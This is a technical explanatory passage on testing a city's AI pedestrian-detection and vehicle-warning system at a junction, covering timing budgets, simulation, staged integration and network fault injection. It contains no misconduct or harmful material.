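- While a person is in the road, no more than four warnings in a row fail to reach the driving software, whatever the reason.

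A tester can check all of these with synchronised clocks and a log at each end. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes the same use of STPA in a hospital setting, where analysts turn unsafe actions into timing constraints and other requirements that a validation team can test.

The analysis also leads to limits outside this calculation. For example, the cabinet needs to detect frozen video. VDA gives a lane-keeping system 100 ms to warn the driver of a camera failure, and points out that stricter monitoring raises more false alarms. The city will also need a limit on false warnings, because needless braking is a hazard.

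All these figures depend on road conditions. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car needs about 28 metres to stop and only 458 ms remain, so the warning comes too late even when no data is lost. The city should record the speed and road surface next to each limit so that no one later applies dry-road limits to a wet road.

Many plans use averages as limits. A cabinet that takes 75 ms to process 95% of frames and 575 ms to process the rest has an average of 100 ms. If the slow frames are the ones with many people in them, the warning will be late on a crowded street, where it is most likely to be needed. An average loss rate also hides whether losses are consecutive. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method for similar reasons. But no owner of a radio link can guarantee that a message will never take longer than 50 ms, so the city also has to state how often it will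 accept a longer delay and in what traffic.

Published requirements for similar services are a useful check. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of safety systems in which vehicles exchange messages with their surroundings, lists a maximum delay of 100 ms for emergency vehicle warnings sent ten times a second. A radio link that only just met that limit would use another 50 ms of the junction's margin, so the system could tolerate three lost warnings instead of four.

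### A record for each interface

Once the limits exist, the city can write a record for each point where data passes from one system to another. A record contains the format, the rate, the greatest data age allowed on arrival, what the receiver trusts, and who owns the sending side. Here are some illustrative entries:

| Interface | Format | Rate | Greatest data age | Trust assumption | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
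| Camera to cabinet | Video frames with capture times | 10 a second | 30 ms | Nobody can alter the video on the way | City |
| Cabinet to car | Signed position and capture time | 10 a second while someone is in the road | 160 ms | Only the cabinet has its signing key | City |
| Issuer to cabinet and cars | Certificates and a list of withdrawn ones | Weekly | 7 days | The issuer checks who applies | Certificate issuer |
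| Satellites to cabinet and cars | Time signal | Once a second | Clock error up to 10 ms | Nobody is imitating the satellites | Satellite operator |

The 160 ms in the second row is the sum of the inference, signing and radio times. It needs its own test, separate from the count of lost warnings. A lost warning does not make the next one older, because each uses a new frame. But a long queue might deliver every warning half a second late, and a tester who only counted losses would miss the delay.

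The format column needs more detail than the table has room for, including units, coordinates and the exact message type. Zhang and colleagues describe one standard message for event alerts and another for objects that roadside equipment has detected. If the cabinet sends one type and a car's software reads only the other, the warnings will arrive but have no effect.

Trust assumptions often go unrecorded because each owner considers only its own failures. VDA describes a supplier whose risk analysis covers its control unit failing to send data, while the customer still has to analyse what happens when other manufacturers' units put faulty data on the same connection. At the junction, the cabinet's supplier might consider only a cabinet that stops sending data. The carmaker therefore needs to consider one that sends a validly signed warning with the wrong position, since the signature identifies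 the sender but does not confirm the position.

The last two rows are services that the cabinet and the cars share. Planners easily leave such services out because they belong to no single link. If the satellite signal is poor, as Zhang and colleagues say it can be among tall buildings, the clocks may drift apart and cars may reject fresh warnings as old. The failure of a shared service can also disable a safeguard when it is needed. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2013 aircraft incident in which a battery malfunctioned and began to smoke. The smoke-removal system could not open its valves because the same malfunction had shut down the unit that powered it.

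To find these services, the city can list what every element on the diagram needs to work. The list will include electricity, time, position, certificates, and perhaps a remote operator who is already busy with other cars.

### When another owner will not give a figure

The carmaker may refuse to disclose how long its software takes to plan. VDA lists confidentiality among the main obstacles to sharing risk analyses between companies, and recommends raising it during contract negotiations. It also suggests that suppliers list their "assumptions of use", the conditions under which their analysis holds. This advice helps when there is a contract, but the city has no contract with most of the carmakers whose cars pass the junction.

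The city's own steps and the radio take 260 ms, and four lost warnings take 400 ms, which leaves 423 ms for the car. The city can therefore ask the carmaker only whether the brakes take hold within 423 ms of a warning's arrival. The carmaker can answer without revealing anything about its planner. A yes is most useful if the carmaker also agrees to report any change that would make the answer untrue.

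If the carmaker does not answer, the city can buy or borrow the car and measure the delay on a closed track, using a radio receiver to record when the warning arrives and a sensor to record when braking begins. The measurement holds only for that software version in those conditions, so the record should label the figure "measured" rather than "guaranteed" and include the version and date. A typical value from the literature cannot replace a measured or guaranteed figure, since nobody has shown that it applies to this car.

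When a figure remains unknown, the city can change something it controls, such as the speed limit. At 12 m/s (43 km/h), a car needs only 12 metres to stop, which leaves 1,917 ms before braking must begin. With the same allowance for lost warnings, the car has 1,257 ms to respond instead of 423. Lowering the limit may therefore do more than months of negotiation, if the cars keep to it. If the city cannot lower the limit, it should restrict its safety claim to the car models for which it has a figure and treat every other car as one that receives no warning.

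## Building the test environment and integrating in stages

The city now has limits but nowhere to test them, since it cannot send people in front of cars on a live street to see whether the cars stop. It can choose among six kinds of test environment. The driving experiments described earlier used two of them, recorded data and simulation. Co-simulation synchronizes separate simulators, for example of traffic, radio and software. Hardware in the loop connects real equipment, such as the cabinet's computer, to a simulated street. A cyber range is an isolated network where security teams can attack copies of real machines. A field trial uses the real equipment outdoors, on a closed track or at the junction.

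| Environment | Interactions it can show | What it hides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How the detector handles real frames, including damaged ones | Anything that depends on the detector's output | Labelling |
| One simulator | Feedback of one kind, such as braking that changes the view | Everything that simulator leaves out, often the network | Modelling the street |
| Co-simulation | Feedback between driving, traffic and radio | Real computing times, and errors in the models | Connecting and checking the simulators |
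| Hardware in the loop | Real computing times, queues and signature checks | Weather and radio reflections in the real street | Equipment, and runs that take as long as real events |
| Cyber range | Effects of attacks and security controls on connected machines | Moving cars, unless a simulator supplies them | Copies of the machines, and skilled staff |
| Field trial | The real combination, including faults nobody modelled | Events too rare or dangerous to stage | Staff, vehicles and closed roads for every run |

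The cheapest environment that includes the interaction being tested is usually the right one. Recorded video is enough to count how many frames in a row the detector misses, provided that the city recorded it at the cabinet, after the video link had degraded it. Whether radio delay stays within the 50 ms limit depends on the buildings and other transmitters around this junction, so the city has to measure the delay there, but it can use a parked car with a receiver and nobody has to step into the road. To test whether a moving car stops after four lost warnings, the city can use co-simulation, which can repeat the event thousands of times, and then a few runs on a closed track. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes a process for combining tests of different realism in this way.

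Some tests are too dangerous even for a track. Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, a NIST white paper, propose testing a similar but less critical system instead, such as a robot vacuum cleaner in place of a self-driving car. They say the method depends on measuring how similar the two systems are. Their own example shows how hard that is, because it gives the vacuum cleaner the same human risk score as the car, the maximum of 9. The comparison also has no separate entries for network delay or security controls, so it could rate two systems as similar even if they receive their data very differently.

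### Keeping the simulators on one clock

No common simulator covers the whole junction. *OpenCAMS* (Ahmad, Abrar and colleagues, 2025) reviews the usual choices. SUMO, a traffic simulator, can simulate thousands of vehicles but has no three-dimensional scene for a camera to film. CARLA, a driving simulator, produces camera images but has no radio network. OMNeT++ simulates the radio messages but not realistic driving. *OpenCAMS* joins all three and advances them together in fixed time steps.

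At the junction, one step could run as follows. The traffic simulator moves every car and pedestrian. The driving simulator draws what the city camera would see and passes the image to the detector. If the detector finds someone, the radio simulator works out which cars receive the warning, and those cars start to brake. Their new speeds go back to the traffic simulator. No simulator starts the next step until the others have finished.

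One program has to keep time for all the simulators. In *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), SUMO does this by coordinating the other simulators' steps. The simulators also need a rule for which one controls each road user, or two of them may move the same car to different places. *A Corridor-Scale CARLA-VISSIM Co-Simulation Framework for Multi-Intersection Urban Traffic* (2026) therefore explicitly assigns each road user to one simulator.

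If the time step is too long, a dangerous design can pass the test. Suppose the simulators exchange data every 100 ms and the coordinating program rounds shorter delays down to zero. In the junction's time budget, the video link, the detector, signing, the radio and the signature check each take less than 100 ms, so the simulation omits all five delays, which total 170 ms. After five lost warnings, a real car would brake 87 ms too late, but the simulated car brakes with 83 ms to spare and stops 1.2 metres short.

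Rounding every delay up to 100 ms causes the opposite error. The five delays then add up to 500 ms instead of 170, and a sound design fails the test after a single lost warning. To avoid both errors, the coordinating program can pass on each message with its exact arrival time, and the car's software can act on it at that time. If halving the step and rerunning the same scenarios changes the results, the step was too long.

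A simulation can also leave out computing time, because the simulated street stands still while the detector works on an image. If a crowded frame takes 575 ms to process on the cabinet's computer, that delay is missing from the simulation unless the tester measures the processing time on the real computer and adds it to the simulated clock. Hardware in the loop avoids this problem because nobody can pause the real equipment, but the simulators then have to run in real time.

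### Radio models that are right on average

Many radio simulators calculate signal strength from formulas that describe a typical street. According to *VaN3Twin* (2025), these formulas give averaged results and often miss the effects of particular obstacles and of interference with individual messages.

Suppose the radio loses 10% of warnings on average. If each loss is independent, the chance of losing five given warnings in a row is 1 in 100,000. If buses instead block the signal for one second in every ten, the average loss is the same, but each bus blocks ten warnings in a row. A simulator with independent losses would almost never show a collision that could happen at the real junction several times a minute, whenever someone was crossing.

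Ray tracing is more detailed because it follows individual radio paths as they bounce off modelled buildings and vehicles. *Toward Digital Network Twins* (2025) compares it with three standard radio models in ns-3, another network simulator. The standard model for 802.11p, a Wi-Fi-based radio for cars, did not account for blocked paths. The model for the newer 5G radio stayed close to the ray-tracing results for most of the simulation. The paper also defines a "packet reception disagreement ratio", the share of messages that are delivered in one simulation but not the other. Because this ratio compares two simulations, it does not show whether either matches a real street.

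### Checking the environment against the street

The city can calculate the same ratio from real messages. It drives a car with a receiver past the junction, records which warnings arrive and when, and repeats the drive in the simulator with the same vehicles in the same places. It should compare the longest runs of lost warnings as well as the totals, because a simulator can lose the right number of messages but at different times from the real network. To check the simulated camera images, the city can film a dummy at marked positions, create the same scenes in the driving simulator, and run the detector on both sets of images. If the detector misses the dummy in 10% of the real frames and 2% of the simulated ones, the simulated frames are too easy.

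How closely the simulator must match the measurements depends on the timing limits. After four lost warnings the car has 13 ms left, so a simulator whose delays are 20 ms too short will pass a car that would hit the pedestrian on the real street. The city should set the tolerance before it sees the comparison. It should also adjust the simulator with measurements from one period and check it with measurements from another. If no bus passed during the measurements, the city has not checked how the simulator handles buses.

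The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that simulations approved for conventional systems will probably need new approval for AI. For example, traffic engineers may have checked that a simulator produces realistic queues, but they had no reason to check whether its pedestrians look like people to a detector.

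Checking each simulator separately does not establish that they work together. *A System-of-Systems Case Study for the Verification of Composed Digital Twins* (Khedr, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a model greenhouse. A digital twin is a digital copy of a physical system that stays synchronised with it and can influence it. Each plant pot has a moisture sensor, a pump, a safety controller and a twin that recommends when to water. All the twins use data from one shared model of the greenhouse air, and a coordinator is meant to divide the water among the pots.

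Khedr and colleagues turned vague qualities into statements that software can check. "Fidelity", for example, became a limit on the difference between predicted and measured moisture. "Substitutability" meant that the model of a pot has to make the same watering decision as the real pot, but that the twin's decision software may choose differently as long as the soil stays within safe limits. From the pot model's files, their tool generated 56 proof obligations, which are statements that must be true for the model to be correct. Of these, 49 concerned the pot itself, and nearly half of those remained unchecked because they involved values that arrive from other components while the system is running. The proofs therefore did not cover the interfaces between components, where proofs matter most in a system of systems.

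The study leaves verification of the combined twins to future work and explains why it will be difficult. Small errors in individual twins may grow when the pots compete for water, and a twin that is safe alone may make decisions that conflict with another's. The junction has the same problem. A traffic simulator that places a bus two metres from its true position is accurate enough for counting vehicles, but the radio simulator uses that position to calculate whether the bus blocks a warning, and a two-metre error may reverse the result. The city therefore has to check the simulators against the street both individually and joined together.

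### Adding one part at a time

Even in a good environment, faults are hard to locate if the city connects everything at once. In April 2024 the US defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office published a framework that divides the testing of AI during systems integration into preparation, execution and review. For this reason, its main advice is to add parts one at a time. If the city connects five parts together and the test fails, the fault may be in any of the five or in any of the ten pairs they form. If four parts already work together and the test fails after the city adds a fifth, the fault is probably in the new part or one of its four pairings.

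The Department of Defense guidebook summarises the framework. In preparation, testers make sure that the rest of the system is stable and that the AI function has completed its isolated tests on realistic inputs. Knowing how it behaves alone lets them make informed adjustments later. During execution, they add a part, test the combination against measures chosen for that step, and record what changed since the previous step. If the review leads to retraining, the AI function has to repeat its isolated tests. The results go into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

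The framework has five test activities. Functionality testing checks whether the combined system does its job, including in conditions absent from the training data, such as a new camera lens. Reliability is the probability that the system keeps doing its job for a stated time under stated conditions. A trained model's performance may fall as its inputs change, even though the model doesn't wear out. Security testing starts from a list of threats and looks for weak links between parts with different levels of protection. Compatibility testing checks that the parts work together in their operating environment and that an update to one has not disrupted another. Interoperability testing covers data exchange, including between different versions. The last two overlap. At the junction, for example, a car that cannot read the cabinet's message format would fail both.

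The city does not have enough control to follow some of this advice. The guidebook says several AI functions may need to be trained together, but the city cannot train its detector together with every carmaker's driving software. When the city cannot get a part, it can test with a stand-in, such as a program that accepts or rejects warnings according to the published rules. A test with a stand-in does not show how the real part behaves, so the city has to repeat the test when the real part arrives.

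The office that owns the framework is changing. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that by November 2026 it had become the Super Intelligence Office and was removing details from its website. In July, the office's page *Pathway to AI Readiness* still listed the framework and no successor. Newer rules cover related work. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, and a manual on cyber testing during development took effect in February 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*. A larger change may follow, because the US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a standard assessment framework for the department's AI models by June 2027.

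### Searching for the detector errors that matter

A detector may make thousands of different errors, and the city cannot replay them all in a full simulation. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, reduce the work by asking first where an error could make a difference. Falsification means searching for a case that breaks a requirement, such as "the car never touches the obstacle". Their algorithm has four steps:

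1. Replace the AI function with a perfect one, simulate many situations, and record those in which the system meets the requirement. Call this set U⁺.
2. Do the same with an AI function that is always wrong, and call the set of safe situations U⁻.
3. Take the situations in U⁺ but not in U⁻. In this "region of uncertainty", the system is safe with a perfect AI function and unsafe with one that is always wrong. Test the real AI function alone on images from this region and collect its errors.
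4. Replay those errors in the full system to find out which of them break the requirement.

The first two steps take few resources because they need no images. At the junction, a car at 15 m/s with a perfect detector can stop for anyone who steps out at least 28.8 metres ahead. If the car gets no warning and its own sensors apply the brakes 1.5 seconds after the person steps out, it needs 41.25 metres. The detector's errors therefore matter only when someone steps out between 28.8 and 41.25 metres ahead, and only in about the first second of video, before the car's own sensors take over. The city should search for cases where the detector misses a person for several frames in a row just as they emerge from behind the vans.

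Dreossi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated emergency-braking system that used radar up to 30 metres and a camera with an image classifier beyond that. They varied the position of the car ahead and the brightness of the image, and spread the samples evenly to avoid gaps. AlexNet, an early neural network, tended to miss a car in the middle of the road in dim images. Replaying such a miss at 25 mph and 40 metres caused a collision. Other misses, including one at 28 mph and 50 metres, were harmless. Another network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than five metres away, but this had no effect because the system didn't use the camera at that distance.

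These networks are now obsolete and the simulated road held a single obstacle, so the result is useful for showing that the method can separate harmful errors from harmless ones. Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot prove that a system is safe. Step 3 also has a gap because it discards every situation that is safe with both the perfect and the always-wrong AI function. An AI function that alternates between right and wrong answers might be worse than either. At the junction, flickering warnings could make a car brake, release and brake again in front of another car. The city should add some of these mixed cases by hand.

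*IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) also limits simulation, in this case when choosing between designs. It uses quick calculations to rule out designs that cannot meet the requirements, and simulates only the rest. The design that is left after simulation must then pass checks by mathematical proof, statistical testing and monitoring while it runs. The method compares whole designs and doesn't search for a detector's errors, so the city could use it before compositional falsification but not instead of it.

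### A plan for the pedestrian warning

The following plan starts with the detector and adds parts until the whole junction is running. It adds signing and the car's checks together because adding either one alone would test little.

| Stage | What is new | Where | Go on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detector on the cabinet's computer | Recorded video | Misses and processing times stay within the limits, including on crowded frames |
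| 2 | Camera and video link | Junction, with no broadcasts | Frames arrive within 30 ms, and the cabinet notices frozen video |
| 3 | Signing and the car's checks | Laboratory, joined by cable | The cabinet signs within 110 ms of capture, and the car's unit accepts genuine warnings |
| 4 | Radio | Junction, with a parked receiver | Warnings arrive within 50 ms, and no more than four in a row fail |
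| 5 | Moving cars and traffic | Co-simulation, with delays and losses from stages 1 to 4 | Cars stop wherever the time budget allows it |
| 6 | Real cabinet and car units | Hardware in the loop | Results match stage 5 within the agreed tolerance |
| 7 | A real car that brakes | Closed track, with a dummy | Brakes take hold within 410 ms of a warning's arrival |
| 8 | Real traffic | Junction, at a reduced speed limit | The limits hold for an agreed period |

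After adding each part, the city repeats some of the earlier tests, because a new part can disrupt an old one. In stage 8, the city can sign the warnings with a test certificate that only trial cars accept. This follows the guidebook's advice to release an AI system in phases, and it keeps other drivers out of the experiment.

Tracing a failure requires a number that stays with the data all the way. The camera gives each frame a number, and the cabinet copies it into any warning based on that frame. The logs then need:

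- the capture time, the arrival time at the cabinet, and a copy of the frame at both ends;
- the detector's output, start and finish times, and version;
- the times of signing and transmission, and the certificate used;
- the time of arrival at the car, the result of every check, and the reason for any rejection;
- the times at which the driving software received the warning and the brakes took hold;
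- the difference between each machine's clock and a common reference.

Suppose the car drives into the dummy in stage 7. The log shows that frame 812 reached the cabinet after 28 ms, the detector found the dummy, the cabinet signed the warning at 104 ms, and the car received it at 133 ms, with every step within its limit. The next entry reads "rejected: too old", and the clock record shows that the car's clock was running 600 ms fast. Without the rejection reason, the team would know only that a warning had arrived and the car had not braked, and might spend weeks looking for a fault in the driving software.

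The carmaker may not want to release its internal logs, but the city needs only the rejection reason and two timestamps from them. The saved video frames show people in the street, and the city's analysis lists a leak of that video as a loss, so the city can keep the frames around each warning or failure and delete the rest within days.

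## Testing the AI function over a realistic network

In stages 2 and 4 of its plan, the city measures the real video link and radio channel, but only under the conditions on the test days. To find out how the detector and the cars perform in worse conditions, it has to damage the data in a controlled way, which engineers call fault injection. Faults on the video link change the detector's input, while faults on the radio link change the input of the car's driving software, which may also be an AI function.

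### Six network faults

| Fault | What the receiver gets | How to inject it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Complete data that describes an earlier moment | Hold every packet for a fixed time |
| Jitter (varying delay) | Two frames close together, then a gap | Vary the holding time, but release packets in order |
| Packet loss | Frames with missing blocks, or no warning at all | Discard packets in a chosen pattern |
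| Limited bandwidth | Coarser video, or a growing queue that makes each frame older than the last | Cap the data rate and set the length of the queue |
| Reordering | An old position after a newer one | Release some packets after later ones |
| Clock error | Correct data that seems newer or older than it is | Shift one machine's clock, or make it drift |

A computer placed between the two ends can inject the first five using netem, a standard Linux tool. To inject clock error, the tester needs access to one of the machines, because editing the times inside the warnings in transit would invalidate their signatures.

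The share of video frames that arrive damaged can be much higher than the link's packet loss rate. If the camera splits each frame into 20 packets and the link loses 1% of packets independently, 18% of frames lose at least one. Video compression makes this worse. Most compressed frames record only what has changed since the previous frame, so the damage stays in the picture until the camera sends a complete frame.

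Testers also need to check what their tool does to the traffic. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) describes a testbed for AI traffic used by 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards, and examines how netem behaves in it. To create jitter, netem gives each packet its own random delay, so later packets can overtake earlier ones. In one set of measurements, with eight packets sent together every 40 ms, 53% to 66% of packets arrived out of order. Mobile networks can restore the order before delivery, so a tester who meant to study jitter might be studying reordering instead. At the junction, this would affect the video much more than the warnings, because the warnings leave the cabinet 100 ms apart.

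It is best to inject faults one at a time before combining them. In one test that Bouazizi reports, an AI service that answers questions about uploaded videos took 5 seconds to respond on a clean network and about 50 seconds on a "congested" one. The congested setting combined low bandwidth, long delay, jitter and loss, so the test does not show how much each contributed to the slowdown. Combined tests are still necessary, because a crowded channel usually causes delay and loss together.

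The order of the runs also matters, especially if the AI function is hosted on another company's servers. One hosted chatbot took 19.5 seconds on average with no added faults and 9.8 seconds on an emulated city mobile network. The added faults are very unlikely to have made it faster. The testbed finished all its runs on one network before starting the next, so the provider's servers may have been busier during the first set. Running the conditions in random order would avoid this problem.

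### Why 10% loss is not a test condition

At the junction, five failed warnings in a row use up the 413 ms margin. If the radio loses 10% of warnings independently, the chance of losing five given warnings is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵), as calculated in the earlier comparison of radio models.

If each loss is instead followed by another with probability 0.8, the chance of losing all of the first five warnings after a pedestrian steps out is 0.1 × 0.8⁴. That is about 4.1%, or one pedestrian in 24. Here are four radio channels with the same average loss:

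| How the radio loses 10% of warnings | Chance of losing five given warnings in a row |
|---|---|
| Exactly every tenth warning | 0% |
| Independently | 0.001% |
| In bursts, with another loss after 80% of losses | 4.1% |
| A bus blocks ten warnings in a row, once every ten seconds | 6% |

A plan that says only "test with 10% packet loss" would allow any of these.

The usual way to describe bursts is a two-state model, also called the Gilbert-Elliott model. The channel is always in either a good state or a bad one. In the simplest version, every message arrives in the good state and none arrives in the bad state. After each message, a good channel turns bad with probability p, and a bad channel turns good with probability r. This gives:

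Average loss = p / (p + r)

Average burst length = 1 / r

In the table's bursty channel, a loss is followed by another with probability 0.8, so r is 0.2. An average loss rate of 10% then requires p = 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.022. The average burst lasts five warnings, or half a second, and the average good period lasts 45 warnings.

These numbers are easy to enter wrongly. Bouazizi found that one version of the testbed's software used the intended average loss as p, so a setting labelled 1% had an expected loss of 2.78%. If the city made the same mistake, it would enter 10% for p and 20% for r, and the radio would lose a third of all warnings. A different netem option, for "correlated" loss, can produce too few losses. When it was set to 0.1% loss with 25% correlation, its formula produced none in ten million draws. The tester should therefore count the losses at the receiving end and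 record how long the runs were.

A two-state model does not always produce bursts, either. *Every Packet Counts* (2026), a paper on image compression, uses one that loses 5.2% of packets in the good state and 38% in the bad state, with p = 0.417 and r = 0.973. If p and r have their usual meanings, the average loss is 15%, which matches the paper's figure, but the bad state rarely lasts longer than one packet and the chance of losing the packet right after a loss is only about 9%. The losses are slightly more spread out than independent ones would be, because they cluster only if p + r is less than 1.

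The detector's misses count towards the same limit of four failures in a row. If it misses 10% of frames independently, the chance that the first five warnings all fail rises from 0.001% to 0.025% when radio losses are independent, and from 4.1% to 4.3% when they are bursty. A better detector would hardly help on the bursty channel, so the city would do better to move the antenna.

Sending every warning twice has a similar weakness. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tested sending messages twice in a simple simulation where four agents need messages to find their way around a grid. When each copy had an independent 80% chance of being lost, both were lost only 64% of the time, and the agents reached 21.9% of their targets instead of 10.0%. At the junction, however, a bus that blocks the first copy will probably block a second sent straight after it.

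### Missing warnings and old warnings

The car's software can detect the gap left by a missing warning, but an old warning may look normal, with a valid signature and a plausible position. If the warning is 900 ms old and the pedestrian is walking at 1.5 m/s, the reported position is wrong by 1.35 metres, which may be the distance between the kerb and the car's path.

In another simulation, Bansal and Gangwani had agents combine their detections into a shared map and measured the result with the F1 score, which falls when agents miss objects or report false ones. The score stayed at 95.8 however many messages the network lost, but fell to 14.0 when the agents shared outdated information. We can learn little from the result for lost messages, because agents that shared nothing also scored 95.8. The drop with outdated information is more worrying, because sharing old data was much worse than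 sharing none.

A car can reject old warnings by comparing the capture time with its own clock, but this works only if the clock is right. In the failed trial described earlier, the car's clock ran fast and the car rejected a fresh warning. A slow clock is more dangerous because the car can accept an old warning. If the clock is 400 ms behind, a warning that is 500 ms old will appear to be 100 ms old, which is within the 160 ms limit. The tester can't detect this from the car's log without a separate record of the clock error.

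The city can test this by running the same scene three times. The warnings stop for half a second in the first run and arrive half a second late in the second. In both runs, the car should fall back on its own sensors. In the third, the warnings are again half a second late, but the car's clock is also half a second slow, so the run shows what the car does with an old position that it treats as current.

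### What a real radio link did to shared perception

Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *COOPERSCENE*, measured a real network for sharing sensor data between vehicles, whereas most research on such sharing assumes a perfect one. They fitted three cars and a roadside unit with laser scanners and commercial C-V2X radios, which use cellular technology to send data directly between vehicles and roadside equipment. They recorded 24 scenes at junctions, motorway ramps and car parks, and labelled the cars in them.

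The researchers then tested six detection methods in which a car combines its own data with data from one to three partners. The partners share feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network computes before it outputs a detection. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. "mAP at 0.5" means that a detection counts only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together.

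Here are the results for V2VNet, the method with the largest messages, and CoSDH, the method with the smallest. The single partner is the roadside unit.

| Method and partners | mAP at 0.5, unlimited network | mAP at 0.5, real radio | Time to deliver one frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet, one partner | 0.42 | 0.33 | 64 s |
| V2VNet, three partners | 0.75 | 0.23 | 107 s |
| CoSDH, one partner | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.3 s |
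| CoSDH, three partners | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.9 s |

Going from one partner to three greatly improved V2VNet on an unlimited network but made it worse on the real radio. Each partner sends 10 megabytes per frame, so on the radio the data is out of date long before it arrives. With three partners on the radio, V2VNet did about as well as a car with no partners, which scored between 0.18 and 0.24 depending on the car and its detector.

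The fall from 0.33 to 0.23 depends partly on which partner came first. When the single partner was another car, V2VNet scored 0.25 on the real radio, so adding two more partners lowered its score by only 0.02. The other five methods still benefited from extra partners, although less than on an unlimited network. No method delivered a frame within the 100 ms interval between frames, and the fastest took 298 ms.

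Wu and colleagues say that accuracy is up to 49% lower on the real radio. This figure appears to be the 0.49 difference in score, from 0.81 to 0.32, for V2VNet with three partners and a required overlap of 0.3, which is a 60% drop. At a required overlap of 0.5, the difference is larger, at 0.52, which is a 69% drop.

The CoSDH figures imply that the radio carried about 1.6 million bits a second. At that rate, a 300-byte pedestrian warning takes 1.5 ms to send, while even CoSDH's smallest message takes six times the junction's 50 ms radio allowance. Sending a finished detection instead of a feature map therefore solves the city's bandwidth problem, but not the other faults. Loss and delay still reduced accuracy when the researchers cut the shared data to fit the radio's capacity.

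*Fresh, Not Full* (Yang, Xu and Yang, 2026) used some of the same recordings to study how old data affects CoSDH. When its messages were eight frames old, CoSDH reported 9,899 vehicles in places that a vehicle had recently left, compared with 467 when there was no delay. Sending more data could also reduce accuracy. A smaller test added updates to the old messages. Updates that were 11.3% of the full message size arrived one frame late, and the detector scored 5.4 points lower (out of 100) than with updates half that size that arrived on time.

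The measured harm of a short delay depends on how strictly position is scored. A one-frame delay caused more than half of the loss seen at eight frames under a strict measure, but less than a tenth under a looser one. The city should therefore choose its measure based on how accurately the car needs to know the pedestrian's position.

Yang, Xu and Yang suggest sending only the parts of the feature map that differ from the receiver's copy. In their replay, this recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy with 6% of the data. However, they acknowledge that the receiver may also need the neighbouring parts to decode each update. That would make the updates about six times larger, too large to arrive on time.

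### Two remedies and the faults they leave out

Two papers from October 2026 describe attempts to make detectors work over poor networks. Both add artificial faults to DAIR-V2X, a set of real recordings from cars and roadside units.

*LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) deals with missing data. The sender compresses its feature map into a small grid, and the receiver fills any gaps using the cells that arrived and its own view of the scene. The method's mAP@0.5 was 0.762 with no loss and 0.669 with 90% of cells missing. A car that received nothing scored 0.593, so the method kept about 45% of the benefit of sharing at 90% loss.

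The main test removes each cell independently, but on a real radio one packet might carry several cells. Wu and colleagues used 2,100-byte packets, which would each hold eight of LR-V2X's cells, so one lost packet could leave a hole eight cells wide. Yang, Bu and colleagues also tested larger holes, and the score fell to 0.642, or about 29% of the benefit. These holes are bursts in space within a single frame, and the paper leaves delay, congestion and bursts over time to future work. Delay is a serious omission, because one 128-kilobyte message would take about 0.65 seconds to send at the rate in the CooperScene measurements.

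The city has another reason to be careful. On a second dataset, LR-V2X was worse at detecting pedestrians than a car with no shared data, even though its average score over cars, trucks and pedestrians was better. Its pedestrian score at 0.5 was 0.174 with no loss and 0.122 with 90% loss, while the car on its own scored 0.309.

The other paper, *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026), deals mainly with late data. Its method takes the last feature map received and adjusts it for the sender's own movement. A neural network then uses earlier maps to estimate what else has changed. The network can alter the map only slightly, and mainly where objects are likely, so a wrong estimate leaves most of the received map intact.

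An irregular delay averaging 500 ms reduced the method's precision at an overlap of 0.7 from 0.664 to 0.635. It reduced the precision of a competing method, LRCP, from 0.669 to 0.611. When the researchers also removed blocks of data, precision fell to 0.621 for the first method and 0.604 for LRCP. They describe this as a stress test, not a model of a real radio channel.

The delays are artificial too. The method sends about one megabyte per frame, which would take around five seconds at the CooperScene rate, ten times the longest average delay in the tests. It also calculates each map's age from timestamps. Yazgan and colleagues tested errors in the vehicles' positions but not in their clocks.

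AI services outside driving have similar gaps in their evidence. Bouazizi reports a test of two models on 125 questions about live video. With up to 10% independent loss, neither model's number of correct answers changed by more than three. At 30% loss, both scored close to chance. Nobody has measured how bursts of loss affect these models.

### Recording real traffic and replaying it

The city can record its own loss patterns instead of guessing at them. It parks a car with a receiver near the junction and sends numbered warnings of the real size at the real rate. The cabinet and the receiver both use satellite time, and they log when each warning leaves and arrives. In one hour the cabinet sends 36,000 warnings. With 10% loss in bursts of five, the log would contain about 720 bursts, enough for a good estimate of their average length. The city should also record at rush hour, when more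 buses pass, and in bad weather.

In the laboratory, a program between the cabinet and the car's unit replays the recording. For each new warning, it looks up the warning sent at the same point in the recording, then delays the new one by the same amount or discards it if the recorded one was lost. Each run should start at a different point in the recording, so that the pedestrian sometimes steps out during a burst. Replay is more faithful than the two-state model when real bursts do not follow the model's pattern of many short bursts and a few long ones. For example, a bus might block about ten warnings every time.

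A network recording is valid only for the traffic that was on the channel at the time. For the network traces in CooperScene, each car and the roadside unit tried to send test data at a constant 5 million bits a second, regardless of how much a detection method would send. The traces show how reception changes as cars move, but the channel would probably be less crowded with a method that sends much less data.

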